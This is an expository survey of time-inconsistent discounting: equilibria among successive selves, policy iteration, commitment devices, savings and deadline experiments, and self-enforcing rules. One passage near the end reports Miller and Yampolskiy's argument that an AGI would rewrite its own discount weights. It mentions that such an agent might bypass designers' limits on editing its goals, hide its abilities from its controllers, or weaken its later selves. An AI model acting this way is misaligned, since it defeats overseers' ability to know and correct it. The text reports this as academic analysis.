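The third assumption bounds the remaining rewards the agent can expect on average over all histories, but the proof considers a single history. If some policy reaches that history with probability p, the remaining rewards after it are worth at most the average bound divided by p, which also falls to zero.

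Without the third assumption, an equilibrium may not exist, as the undiscounted waiting game shows. Each self can wait without losing anything, so it can get at least as much as any later self. The self at step m can get m/(m+1) by collecting, and this approaches 1 as m grows, so in an equilibrium every self would have to expect at least 1. Every reward in the game is less than 1, so there is no equilibrium, even if the selves can choose at random. In each shortened game only the last self collects, so as T grows these policies converge to "never collect". This limit is not an equilibrium, because any self would gain by collecting.

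### The waiting game with a two-step horizon

The constant-horizon agent with H = 2, which never collects if it is naive, counts only the present step and the next one. Its equilibrium policies are easy to find because each self cares only about what the next self does.

A self collects exactly when the next self would wait. If the next self would collect, waiting brings (n+1)/(n+2), which is more than the n/(n+1) from collecting now, so the self at step n waits. If the next self would wait, waiting brings no reward that the self at step n counts, so it collects.

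Two deterministic policies satisfy this condition at every step. In one, the selves at odd steps collect, so the agent takes 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the selves at even steps collect, so the agent takes 2/3 at step 2. The first self's best plan is also to collect at step 2, so its regret is zero under the even policy and 1/6 under the odd one.

The shortened games switch between these two policies:

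| Last step with a reward, T | Selves that collect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1/2 |

The last self always collects, the one before it waits, and the choices keep alternating back to step 1. Whether the agent collects at step 1 therefore depends on whether T is odd or even, however large T is. The policies for odd T converge to one equilibrium and those for even T to the other, so the full list does not converge. This is why the existence proof requires only part of the list to converge.

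A longer horizon adds equilibria. With horizon H, a self collects exactly when none of the next H − 1 selves would. In a deterministic equilibrium, every H-th self therefore collects, starting at any step from 1 to H. With H = 100, the 100 such equilibria have rewards ranging from 1/2 to 100/101.

Some inconsistent agents don't have this problem. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98, the only equilibrium is for the agent to collect at the first step. Every self from step 2 on prefers collecting immediately to anything it could get later. The first self therefore knows that if it waits, the next self will collect 2/3, and it prefers 1/2 now.

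Lattimore and Hutter remark that the equilibrium is unique if every self values any two policies differently. In a game with a last step, it is enough that every self values any two different outcomes differently, but in an endless game this does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. For example, an agent might give weights of 1, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to rewards at delays of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the waiting game, none of its selves is indifferent between two collection dates. Yet the odd and even policies are both equilibria, because each self prefers the next step's reward to its own, and its own to any later one. The game has more than one equilibrium because it has no last step.

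### Choosing at random

If selves may choose at random, there are more equilibria. A self is willing to randomise only if collecting and waiting are worth the same to it. With H = 2, the self at step n is indifferent if the next self collects with a probability p such that

n/(n+1) = p × (n+1)/(n+2)

This gives p = n(n+2)/(n+1)², or 1 − 1/(n+1)². If every self from step 2 on collects with probability 1 − 1/n², where n is its own step, no self has a reason to deviate. The probabilities are 3/4 at step 2, 8/9 at step 3 and 15/16 at step 4. The first self is indifferent too, with a value of 1/2.

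As long as the later selves keep to the formula, the second self is indifferent as well, so it can collect with a different probability q. If q is above 3/4, the first self waits and expects 2q/3. Every value between 1/2 and 2/3 is therefore the first self's value in some equilibrium.

### What the agent can expect of itself

Strotz wanted the agent to choose the best plan among those it will follow. This advice assumes that the agent can work out which plans it will follow. In the waiting game with H = 2, an agent that knows all its weights and reasons perfectly may still be unable to tell whether its second self will collect. The first self should take 1/2 if it expects the odd policy and wait if it expects the even policy.

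Each expectation is self-fulfilling if all the selves share it. If their expectations differ, the result can be worse than either equilibrium. The first self may wait because it expects the second to collect, while the second waits because it expects the third to collect. A naive agent makes this mistake at every step.

So an equilibrium policy is rational only in the sense that each self acts well given what it expects the others to do. This gives no reason to expect one equilibrium instead of another. Lattimore and Hutter list the question of which equilibrium to expect as an open problem, and find it surprisingly understudied. They also see it as a reason to give artificial agents time-consistent weights.

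### A continuum of ways to save

Ordinary models of saving have the same problem as the waiting game. In *Consumption–Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (2003), Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied a saver with quasi-hyperbolic weights and an endless life. They found that even without uncertainty, the model has a continuum of equilibria, as many as there are points on a line. In these equilibria, how much a self saves depends only on its present wealth, but changes in jumps as wealth rises. Different equilibria can lead to different long-run levels of wealth.

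Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, find a similar continuum in continuous time. They extend earlier work by Ekeland and Ali Lazrak, who used discount weights that are an average of two exponentials. Suppose the two discount rates are 2 and 10 percent a year, with equal shares, and capital settles at a steady level in the long run. Let r be the return on extra capital at that level. If a self leaves slightly more capital than usual, later selves gradually consume the surplus. Let s be the rate at which the surplus shrinks. For smooth saving rules, no self gains from a small change at the steady level if

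1 = (r + s) × (0.5/(0.02 + s) + 0.5/(0.10 + s))

If later selves consume a surplus very slowly, s is close to zero and r is about 3.3 percent. If s is 10 percent, r is 5 percent. If later selves consume a surplus almost immediately, r approaches 6 percent, the saver's discount rate for the near future.

How much is worth saving thus depends on what a self expects its later selves to do. A self that expects its successors to preserve extra capital accepts a lower return, so it builds up more. With a single discount rate, the formula gives a return equal to that rate for every s, so all these long-run levels are the same.

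Ekeland and colleagues also consider a planner who cares partly about discounted satisfaction and partly about its level in the infinitely distant future. This planner may have no best plan but still has a continuum of equilibria. Each long-run level of capital can be reached either only from below or only from above.

### Proposals for selecting an equilibrium

An example by Skalse and Abate, in which the same choice keeps coming back, is useful for comparing the proposals. An agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 1 can take a reward of 1 or start a task that gives a reward of 100 after 29 steps. If it takes the reward of 1, there is a 99 percent chance that it faces the same choice two steps later and a 1 percent chance that the game ends. The table shows how the agent values different plans when it faces the choice.

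| Small rewards taken before starting the task | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| 1 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 3.90 |
| 33 | 3.338 |
| 34 | 3.326 |
| Never starts the task | 3.01 |

Skalse and Abate argue that every equilibrium policy must randomise here. Their argument is correct for policies that ignore how often the agent has faced the choice before. If the policy can depend on that number, the agent can start the task at every 34th opportunity and take the small reward at all the others. A self that should take the small reward is at most 33 opportunities away from the next start, so waiting is worth more than 3.333 to it. If a self that should start the task didn't, the next start would be 34 opportunities later, which is worth only 3.326 to it. The first start can come at any of the first 34 opportunities, so there are 34 equilibria of this kind.

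**The first mover's choice.** Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the equilibrium, since it moves first. In the waiting game it would choose the even policy, and in the task example it would choose to start after three small rewards.

But the first self cannot make later selves accept its choice. At the second opportunity, the agent faces the same situation as before, so if the self then in charge can also choose, it too will put three small rewards before the task. If every self does this, the agent never starts the task, and the outcome is worth 3.01 instead of 4.22. Similarly, in the waiting game, the second self would prefer that the third collect. A sophisticated agent therefore behaves like a naive one if each of its selves is given the first mover's choice.

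Economists often consider only policies that depend on the agent's current state, not on how it got there. In the task example, this rules out all 34 counting policies and leaves a random policy, in which the agent starts the task with a probability of a little over 1 percent at each opportunity.

This policy is simple, and every self has the same reason to follow it. But a self that randomises must be indifferent between starting at once and waiting, so its value is 3.33, the value of starting at once. No equilibrium can give a self less than this, because each self is free to start. Under the restriction, every self therefore gets the lowest value possible in equilibrium.

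In other problems, more than one equilibrium policy satisfies the restriction. Both deterministic policies in the waiting game satisfy it, since the reward offered is different at every step. Krusell and Smith's infinitely many equilibria also satisfy it.

**Reconsideration-proofness.** Narayana Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-Proofness* (1996) proposes another test, for problems that look the same at every step. Some equilibria last only because a deviation would lead to a worse equilibrium. That threat is not believable, because a later self in an unchanged situation could reconsider and return to the better equilibrium. The test requires an equilibrium to have the same value after every history, and this value must be at least as high as that of any other equilibrium with this property.

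The counting policies in the task example fail the test because a self whose turn it is to start the task gets 3.33, but could get 4.22 if the agent restarted the schedule at a better point. In any equilibrium, some self must start the task with positive probability, and that self gets 3.33. If all selves must have the same value, they all get 3.33, so the test again leads to the lowest value.

The test identifies a weakness of policies that depend on the past, including personal rules that treat one lapse as a sign of more to come. But it also removes equilibria that every self would like at least as much, and it doesn't apply directly to the waiting game, where no two steps are alike.

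### Averages of sophisticated policies

Ties can also produce several equilibria in short games. In another example by Skalse and Abate, the agent can take a reward of 1/2 at once or move on. If it moves on, then one step later it chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after a further step. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, the second self values both options at 1, so it may choose either. The first self values the reward of 1 at 1/2 and the reward of 2 at 2/3.

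In one sophisticated policy, the agent moves on and then waits for the 2. In another, it takes the 1/2 at once and would have taken the 1 if it had moved on. The first self has no reason to deviate from the second policy, because moving on would also be worth 1/2.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that is not sophisticated, even though both original policies are. Under the average policy, the second self takes the reward of 1 half the time, so moving on is worth 7/12 to the first self. But half the time, the first self still takes the reward of 1/2, which is less than 7/12.

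For a time-consistent agent, any such mixture of best policies is also a best policy. A researcher can therefore describe all of them by giving each action a score and allowing the agent any action with the highest score. Sophisticated policies cannot always be described this way. This is a difficulty for Skalse and Abate, who want to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

They solve this by assuming that an agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability. In games of limited length, this always gives exactly one policy. The choice is convenient but somewhat arbitrary, because the result depends on how we count actions. If the second self had two different ways to take the 1, it would take it with probability 2/3, and moving on would be worth 5/9 instead of 7/12.

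### Why policy iteration can fail

Computer scientists often find a best policy by policy iteration. They start with any policy, work out its value, change each action to the one that is best if the agent follows the old policy afterwards, and repeat. For a time-consistent agent, no round makes the policy worse. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, explain that this isn't guaranteed for a time-inconsistent agent. The method also has no fixed target, since an equilibrium's value depends on a policy that nobody knows yet.

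This method can fail to converge, as the waiting game with H = 2 shows. If the starting policy is "always wait", each self does best to collect, so the next policy is "always collect". Given that policy, each self does best to wait, so the method returns to "always wait" and repeats the cycle forever. With a last step T, it would finish after at most T rounds, because the last self's choice is fixed after the first round, the choice of the self before it after the second, and so on.

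In *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) find conditions under which a similar method converges for agents that decide when to stop a random process in continuous time. The agents' discount functions must show decreasing impatience, meaning that the weight for a combined delay is at least the product of the weights for its parts. Hyperbolic weights meet this condition, but the constant-horizon agent with H = 2 does not, because it gives full weight to a delay of one step and none to a delay of two.

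Different starting policies can lead to different equilibria, and Huang and Nguyen-Huu use this to select one. An agent starts with what it would do without foresight, such as the naive policy, and improves it by repeated reasoning until no self wants to change it, so the equilibrium it reaches depends on its habits. This describes how a real agent might reach an equilibrium, but doesn't show that this equilibrium is better than the others.

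Another obstacle is that the usual recursion, the Bellman equation, no longer works. Many algorithms use it to calculate today's value from tomorrow's. Ko and Huh (2026) point out in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* that this works only if the weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts, each judged by the self at the start of that part. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, a two-step delay has a weight of 1/3, but two separate one-step delays have weights of 1/2 each, and their product is 1/4. Tomorrow's value therefore does not contain enough information to calculate today's.

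Ko and Huh avoid the recursion by simulating many possible futures from each decision point, always weighting rewards as the agent does at that point. They use these simulations to estimate how much a small change in the agent's situation would be worth, and then choose the best action. Their method was more accurate than several standard ones on problems with hyperbolic and survival-based discounting, but all these problems had a final date.

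### Rewarding randomness

Entropy regularisation makes policy iteration more stable by giving the agent a bonus for choosing at random. The bonus is a number λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The agent's best response is then to choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/λ). Its probabilities shift gradually as the values change, whereas without the bonus it would switch abruptly when one action became slightly better than another.

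In the waiting game with H = 2, suppose each self counts only the bonus for its own choice. Late in the game, where all rewards are close to 1, a self that expects the next one to collect with probability p collects with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(1−p)/λ))

With a large bonus (λ = 0.5), policy iteration converges to a probability of about 0.66 from any starting policy, but this policy is unlike any equilibrium of the original game. A small bonus (λ = 0.05) changes the game less, but policy iteration ends up alternating between probabilities of about 0.5 and almost 1.

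*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) proves general results of both kinds for problems with no last step. The agent can have infinitely many possible states, and its rewards can be unbounded, as long as they don't grow too fast. Because its responses are gradual, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the game with the bonus has an equilibrium. As λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game, which may involve randomising.

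Cao and Wang's proof, like Lattimore and Hutter's, solves a sequence of easier games and takes a limit. Cao and Wang make the choices smoother, while Lattimore and Hutter shorten the game. Cao and Wang's equilibrium depends only on the current state and date. Lattimore and Hutter's is deterministic but may depend on the whole history.

Cao and Wang also prove that if discounting is strong enough, the game with the bonus has only one equilibrium and policy iteration approaches it exponentially fast. The resulting policy is also nearly an equilibrium of the original game. One part of the remaining error shrinks as λ decreases, and another shrinks as the number of rounds increases. But the proof requires stronger discounting for smaller λ, so λ cannot simply be set close to zero.

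This example shows what can happen when discounting is weak. An agent in a bad situation loses 2 at every step and can leave by taking a one-time extra loss of 4. It chooses the probability of leaving at each step. Its weight for a delay of k steps is the average of 0.99^k and 0.01^k, so it halves the value of anything that isn't immediate and then discounts slowly. The bonus is small (λ = 0.01).

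If the agent expects its later selves to leave with a probability of about 1 percent at each step, its future losses are worth about 51. That is more than the 4 it would lose by leaving now, so it almost certainly leaves at once. If it expects them to leave at the next opportunity, its future losses are worth about 3, so it stays, though the bonus still gives it about a 1 percent chance of leaving. From the usual starting point, policy iteration alternates between these two responses forever. It never reaches the only equilibrium that does not depend on the date, in which the agent leaves with a probability of about 49 percent at each step.

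Without the bonus, this game also has deterministic equilibria in which the agent leaves at every third step. If the next chance to leave is one or two steps away, the future losses are worth 3 or 3.94, so the agent stays. If the next chance is three steps away, the losses are worth 4.89, so the agent leaves.

### Continuous time

When time is continuous, a self that acts for only an instant has no effect on the total reward. Researchers therefore let each self control a very short interval, and compare the self's gain from deviating with the interval's length as that length shrinks to zero. Ekeland and colleagues define equilibrium saving this way.

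For problems with a final date, Huang and colleagues prove that policy iteration with an entropy bonus converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium from any sufficiently smooth starting point. They have no known target to measure distance from, so they show that successive rounds get closer and closer to each other. Their proof covers agents that can steer a randomly moving quantity but cannot change how strongly it fluctuates. They extend the result to problems with no final date under extra conditions on discounting. The example of the agent in a bad situation shows why some such condition is needed.

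Wei and Yong handle the lack of a last self by assuming that discounting becomes exponential beyond some long delay. They solve the distant future as an ordinary time-consistent problem, then work backwards through the period before it. But the assumption is about the delay, not the agent's age, so when the distant future arrives, the self then in charge still discounts its near future as earlier selves did and may not follow the solution. The method works if discounting becomes exponential from a certain age on, because the later selves then agree with each other and backward induction can start from that age.

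Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, look for a definition that works for any kind of time. They call a stopping time T approachable if, at every moment before T, some later stopping time, no later than T, is at least as good as stopping at once. They prove that there is always a latest approachable time and propose it as a candidate for when a sophisticated agent should stop.

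This avoids having to choose among equilibria, but the comparison doesn't account for whether later selves would stop at the better time. In the waiting game with H = 2, the next step always brings more than the present one, so every collection date is approachable. Waiting forever passes the same test, and the agent never collects.

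## Binding later selves and keeping to rules

An agent that plans around its later selves treats their choices as fixed, but it can often do better by influencing those choices. It might remove or penalise some of their options, change the weights they will use, or adopt a rule that each later self has a reason to keep.

### The price of a binding plan

Strotz gave the name precommitment to making a future choice irrevocable, or attaching a penalty to choosing differently. Its value to an agent is whatever the agent would otherwise lose to its later selves. The agent with 100 units of cake and β = 1/2, for instance, wants on day 1 to eat 50, 25 and 25 units, but knows that it will eat 50, 33.3 and 16.7. Suppose it could lock 25 units away until day 3. By the first self's weights, this would raise the value of its prospects by

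½ ln(25/33.3) + ½ ln(25/16.7) ≈ 0.059

Losing 2.9 percent of the cake would lower the value by the same amount, so the agent would trade up to 2.9 units for the lock. A naive agent would trade nothing, because it already expects to eat 25 units on each of the last two days.

The second self, with 50 units left, would give up to 2.75 of them to be free of the lock and divide the rest two to one. A fine of more than 2.75 units for eating too much on day 2 therefore works as well as a lock, and the agent never incurs it.

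A fine that is too small leaves the agent worse off than no fine at all. Suppose the agent expects its second self to have a β of 0.7. A fine of 0.8 units would deter such a self, so the agent sets the fine at 1 to be safe. But the second self's β is 1/2, so it pays the fine and eats 32.7 units, leaving 16.3 for day 3.

Strotz saw precommitment in everyday life. People saved in Christmas clubs despite the low returns, and he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this lost him interest. He also noticed that people like their commitments to start later. The cake eater wants restraint on day 2 but still eats half the cake on day 1. Similarly, the US Army let volunteers begin with a furlough, which Strotz thought attracted men who wanted the security of the army, but not yet.

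Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, objected that foreseeing a change of preference is not enough to justify preventing it. In their example, a man shopping at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner but knows that he will prefer meat by dinner time. Buying fish is reasonable only if his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. Strotz tacitly made such a judgement. He trusted people to divide their money between distant years, so he would have let them bind themselves as long as the binding period began a couple of years later.

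### Why people do not bind themselves more often

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why precommitment is not more common, and he attributed this to uncertainty. People do not know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open, as well as to bind themselves.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much choice a person should leave to a later self. In their model, the later self divides a sum between spending and saving after learning how urgent its present needs are. Nobody else can observe this urgency, so no contract can depend on it. With logarithmic rewards and urgency θ, the first self values spending c and saving k at θ·ln c + ln k, while the later self multiplies the second term by β.

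Suppose the sum is 100, β is 1/2, and θ is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The table compares several arrangements. The last column shows the most that the first self would pay to have each one rather than leave the later self free.

| Arrangement | Spending if need is low | Spending if need is high | Worth to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Spending fixed at 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.1 |
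| Must save at least 40 | 50 | 60 | 3.3 |
| May spend only 37.5 or 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 5.1 |
| First self's ideal | 33.3 | 60 | 5.4 |

Full commitment is better than full freedom here, but requiring a minimum amount of saving is better than either. Letting the later self choose only between spending 37.5 and spending 62.5 is better still. A later self with a low need would like to spend 50 but can't. It finds the two allowed amounts equally good, so a tiny adjustment makes it choose the smaller one.

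Amador and colleagues prove that when needs can take any value within certain limits, the best arrangement always includes a minimum amount of saving. Some later selves want to spend more than any need could justify to the first self, so the first self gains nothing by letting them choose among large amounts.

A minimum alone is enough if very urgent needs are not too much rarer than slightly less urgent ones. More exactly, over the range of needs in which the minimum does not bind, a 1 percent increase in θ must not reduce its probability density by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent. This limit is 3 percent for β = 1/2 and 11 percent for β = 0.9, so the condition is easier to meet when the bias is slight. If the condition fails, removing some middle options helps, as in the table. With three possible needs, the best arrangement can include an option that wastes some of the money, to keep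 other selves from choosing it.

How strict the minimum should be depends on the bias. If every θ from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely and β is 0.8, the first self should require savings of 44.4, which restricts the later self half the time. If β is 1/2, it should require savings of 50, which never leaves the later self any choice. The agent can set such a minimum without a contract by putting part of its wealth into an asset it cannot sell early. Halac and Yared extend the theory to governments tempted to overspend and to needs that persist from one period to the next.

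### A savings account without an exit

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people would choose a savings account whose only added benefit was that it kept them from withdrawing their money early. They surveyed 1,777 present and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines, and the bank offered the new account to 710 of them, chosen at random. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one. Clients chose a date or an amount as their goal and could not withdraw money before they reached it, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family.

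Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 percent) opened the account. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. This was only about 8 dollars, but it equaled 81 percent of what the clients had held in the bank before. Half of the accounts received no deposit after the first, so most of the increase must have come from a minority of clients.

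The bank also visited a third group to encourage them to save in their existing accounts. The average difference in savings between this group and the clients offered the new account could be due to chance. But clients offered the new account were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings by more than a fifth, which suggests that the lock itself had some effect.

Before the offer, the researchers had asked people to choose hypothetically between money now and money in a month, and between money in six months and money in seven. Women who were more impatient in the first choice than in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, as if they expected to change their minds. That estimate is imprecise, and men showed no clear effect.

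Even so, people may pay for fewer options without their preferences changing. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that they do so because they find an available temptation too hard to resist. On this reading, someone who buys an illiquid asset is better off in every period, whereas on Strotz's reading the first self gains and the second loses. Ashraf and colleagues say their results support either theory. Some clients may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives.

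### Deadlines that people set for themselves

In another well-known test, Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), 99 professionals taking a course had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class set their own deadlines and lost 1 percent of the grade for each day they were late. They could always hand in a paper early, so they had nothing to gain from early deadlines, but only 27 percent of them put all three deadlines on the last day. The class that set its own deadlines had an average grade of 85.7, against 88.8 in the class with fixed deadlines.

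Ariely and Wertenbroch then paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came second, and those with a single deadline at the end came last. The researchers concluded that people know they procrastinate and bind themselves, but not tightly enough.

The second experiment did not replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated it with 124 participants and twice the pay. About 93 percent of those who could set deadlines for the first two texts did so, but the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. The original instructions no longer existed, so the two experiments may have differed in details. But Hyndman and Bisin had obtained nearly the same results a year earlier with another 120 participants. *Psychological Science*,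 which published the original experiment, published the replication in 2026.

Deadlines can also make people less likely to finish. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment by Burger and colleagues, who paid students $95 if they studied for 75 hours within five weeks. Over 60 percent of the students succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40 percent did when they also had to meet weekly targets.

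In Bisin and Hyndman's *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2020), many students chose to set binding deadlines, but deadlines did not increase the share of tasks they completed. In a conference version of the same title, students who could set deadlines completed the fewest tasks, significantly fewer than students whose deadlines all fell at the end. Bisin and Hyndman attribute this to students putting off the work until just before a deadline and then finding that it took longer than they expected.

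Like a lock on savings, a deadline removes the chance to act later, when conditions may be better. It also gives no protection against a self that misjudges the task. High take-up is weak evidence that a commitment helps, since the drawbacks of setting a deadline come only later.

### An agent that rewrites its own weights

An agent that could rewrite its own discount function would not need locks or fines to bind its later selves. abramdemski (2012) suggested in *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that a hyperbolic agent with this ability would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, so its discounting would flatten over the rest of its life.

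Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, make the same argument about an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can reason about any subject at least as well as people can. Suppose its weight for a delay of t steps is 1/(1+t). They expect it to change this to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of steps since the change. These are the frozen hyperbolic weights that make an agent time-consistent. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, the agent can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers the 30, but on Tuesday it would take the 16. If it rewrites its weights on Monday, it waits for the 30.

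Rewriting a later self's weights has two advantages over a lock. The cake eater's second self would give something up to escape from a lock, but a self with rewritten weights agrees with the plan, so it has no wish to escape. Rewriting also leaves the later self free to respond to what it learns. In the example with uncertain needs, a later self that no longer undervalued saving would spend 33.3 or 60, as the first self wants. Strotz's reason for not binding oneself is therefore a much weaker objection to changing one's weights.

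Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent must want this change. They say that if it found its later choices acceptable, it would already have the preferences behind them. They are partly right. By its present weights, an agent loses nothing if its later selves follow its best plan, and it usually gains. But this does not show that the agent will make the change.

The agent has to foresee its changes of mind, which a naive agent does not. Rewriting its weights may also take effort, and an agent that trusts itself to do it later may keep putting it off, as Akerlof did with a parcel he meant to send. The delay matters because each self would fix the weights it has at the time, so an agent that waits until Tuesday takes the 16.

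Miller and Yampolskiy give their own reasons why an agent might not make the change, at least at first. Its designers may have prevented it from editing its goals, or it may dislike changing itself. It may be able to bind its later selves in another way, such as by making them less intelligent, though this is dangerous if they face situations that the first self cannot foresee. It may want to hide its abilities from the people who control it. It may be too busy collecting resources that the expansion of the universe would otherwise put out of reach.

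Their last reason is that time passes more slowly for an agent that travels very fast, so the agent may lack a fixed measure of elapsed time. Such an agent still remains consistent if it attaches its weights to the readings of its own clock, because the weight of each reading never changes. But two copies whose clocks have drifted apart can disagree, just as frozen agents with different starting dates can.

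Rewriting also leaves the agent unable to rank some endless streams of utility, because the frozen hyperbolic weights still have an infinite sum.

abramdemski mentions another way to become consistent, in which the present self adopts the steep discounting it expects of its later selves, as in the advice to seize the day. Miller and Yampolskiy's argument counts against this for an agent that chooses by its present weights, since such an agent has no reason to want less of what it now values.

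They advise designers to choose time-consistent preferences from the start. Their argument also implies that a designer who gives a capable agent sliding hyperbolic weights cannot rely on it to keep them. If the agent changed them, it would become more patient as it aged, which the designer may not have intended.

### Deciding five choices at once

People can change how they group their choices, even though they cannot change their discount weights. Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that this regrouping is the basis of willpower.

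Suppose a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 can take a reward of 0.6 now or a reward of 1 at the next step. It values the later reward at only 0.5, so it takes the 0.6. Now suppose it will face this choice five times, at intervals of five steps, and must decide all five at once.

| Choice | Value of taking 0.6 | Value of waiting for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| In 5 steps | 0.100 | 0.143 |
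| In 10 steps | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| In 15 steps | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| In 20 steps | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Total | 0.821 | 0.830 |

The agent prefers to wait in every choice except the first, and the total gain from waiting in those choices exceeds the loss from waiting in the first. With only four choices, it would still take the 0.6 each time. Bundling never changes what a geometric agent chooses, because the discounted values of the two rewards have the same ratio in every pair.

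Ainslie argues that quasi-hyperbolic weights do not explain this well. He considers rewards of 10 that arrive every ten steps, starting ten steps from now. If the first reward is discounted to a value of 1, the first four together are worth 2.15 with hyperbolic weights but only 1.11 with geometric ones, and later rewards add almost nothing to the geometric total. The extra factor β does not help, since it applies equally to all delayed rewards. But this comparison assumes a very low δ. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, bundling four of the choices in the table is enough to make an agent wait. Ainslie replies that people are born with steep discounting and have to learn patience, so a theory of willpower should not start from a high δ.

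Ainslie reports several experiments on bundling, in which one decision settles a series of choices. In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to decide all five at once. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats, which chose the larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice settled the next three trials. Rats have no beliefs about willpower, so the effect probably comes from the way delayed rewards add up.

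In these experiments, the researchers imposed the binding. An agent that is free to choose each time can take the 0.6 now and plan to wait in the other four choices. This plan is worth 0.930, which is more than either total in the table. When the next choice arrives, the agent can make the same exception again. To benefit from bundling, it needs some reason to believe that an exception now will lead to more exceptions later.

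### A rule that enforces itself

Suppose the choice between 0.6 now and 1 at the next step comes up at every step, forever, and the agent is quasi-hyperbolic with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Its rule is to wait every time. If it ever breaks the rule, it will take the 0.6 from then on. Leaving out any reward already on its way, the two options are worth

keeping the rule: 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5

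breaking it: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 3.3

Each self therefore keeps the rule. If one self broke it, the later selves would indulge too. This response is also an equilibrium, because a self that expects the others to indulge regardless of what it does prefers the 0.6 it gets from indulging to the 0.45 it would get by waiting. So the rule is an equilibrium policy even without a lock or fine to enforce it.

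The rule works only if later choices depend on the present one. Ainslie illustrates this with a thought experiment by Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. The agent with the 0.6 is in the same position.

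| What later selves will do | Value of waiting now | Value of taking 0.6 now |
|---|---|---|
| Indulge in any case | 3.15 | 3.30 |
| Wait in any case | 4.50 | 4.65 |
| Copy the present self | 4.50 | 3.30 |

Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting once but loses if defection then spreads. Two countries may refrain from using nuclear weapons for this reason.

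As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule unravels from the end if the agent knows which step is the last, even if it is a million steps away. The last self has no later selves to influence by keeping the rule, so it takes the 0.6. The self before it can predict this, so it takes the 0.6 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier self.

An agent can keep the rule if it doesn't know when the end will come and the chance of continuing is high enough. If there is always a probability s of another step, the agent's effective discount factor is 0.9 × s. Keeping the rule is worthwhile as long as this factor is at least 0.75, which means s must be at least 5/6. When s is exactly 5/6, the agent expects only five more steps on average, yet it can keep a rule that would collapse for an agent certain of having exactly a million.

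### Whether later selves would forgive a lapse

The threat of permanent relapse is doubtful, because carrying it out after a lapse would give every later self 3.3, while forgiving the lapse and returning to the rule would give each of them 4.5. But if the present self expects forgiveness, a lapse is worth 4.65 to it, and the rule no longer deters lapses.

A shorter relapse is more believable. Two steps of indulgence after a lapse reduce the value of lapsing from 4.65 to 4.39, which is enough to deter it. The two selves that carry out the relapse prefer indulging, which gives them 4.515 and 4.65, to returning to the rule at once. However, the first of them would rather end the relapse after its own step, and a one-step relapse is too short to deter a lapse. If every self can shorten the relapse like this, the rule fails.

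In theory, a relapse of random length solves this problem. After each step of indulgence, the agent tosses a weighted coin and returns to the rule with probability 4/9; otherwise it indulges again. A self in the middle of a relapse then values its prospects at 4.5, the same as a self that is keeping the rule, so neither would gain by pretending that the past had been different. A lapse is worth only 4.38, so a self that is keeping the rule does better to continue. This version passes Kocherlakota's test of reconsideration, which permanent relapse fails. But it requires a coin that the agent cannot toss again when it dislikes the result, and people rarely have such a device for their resolutions.

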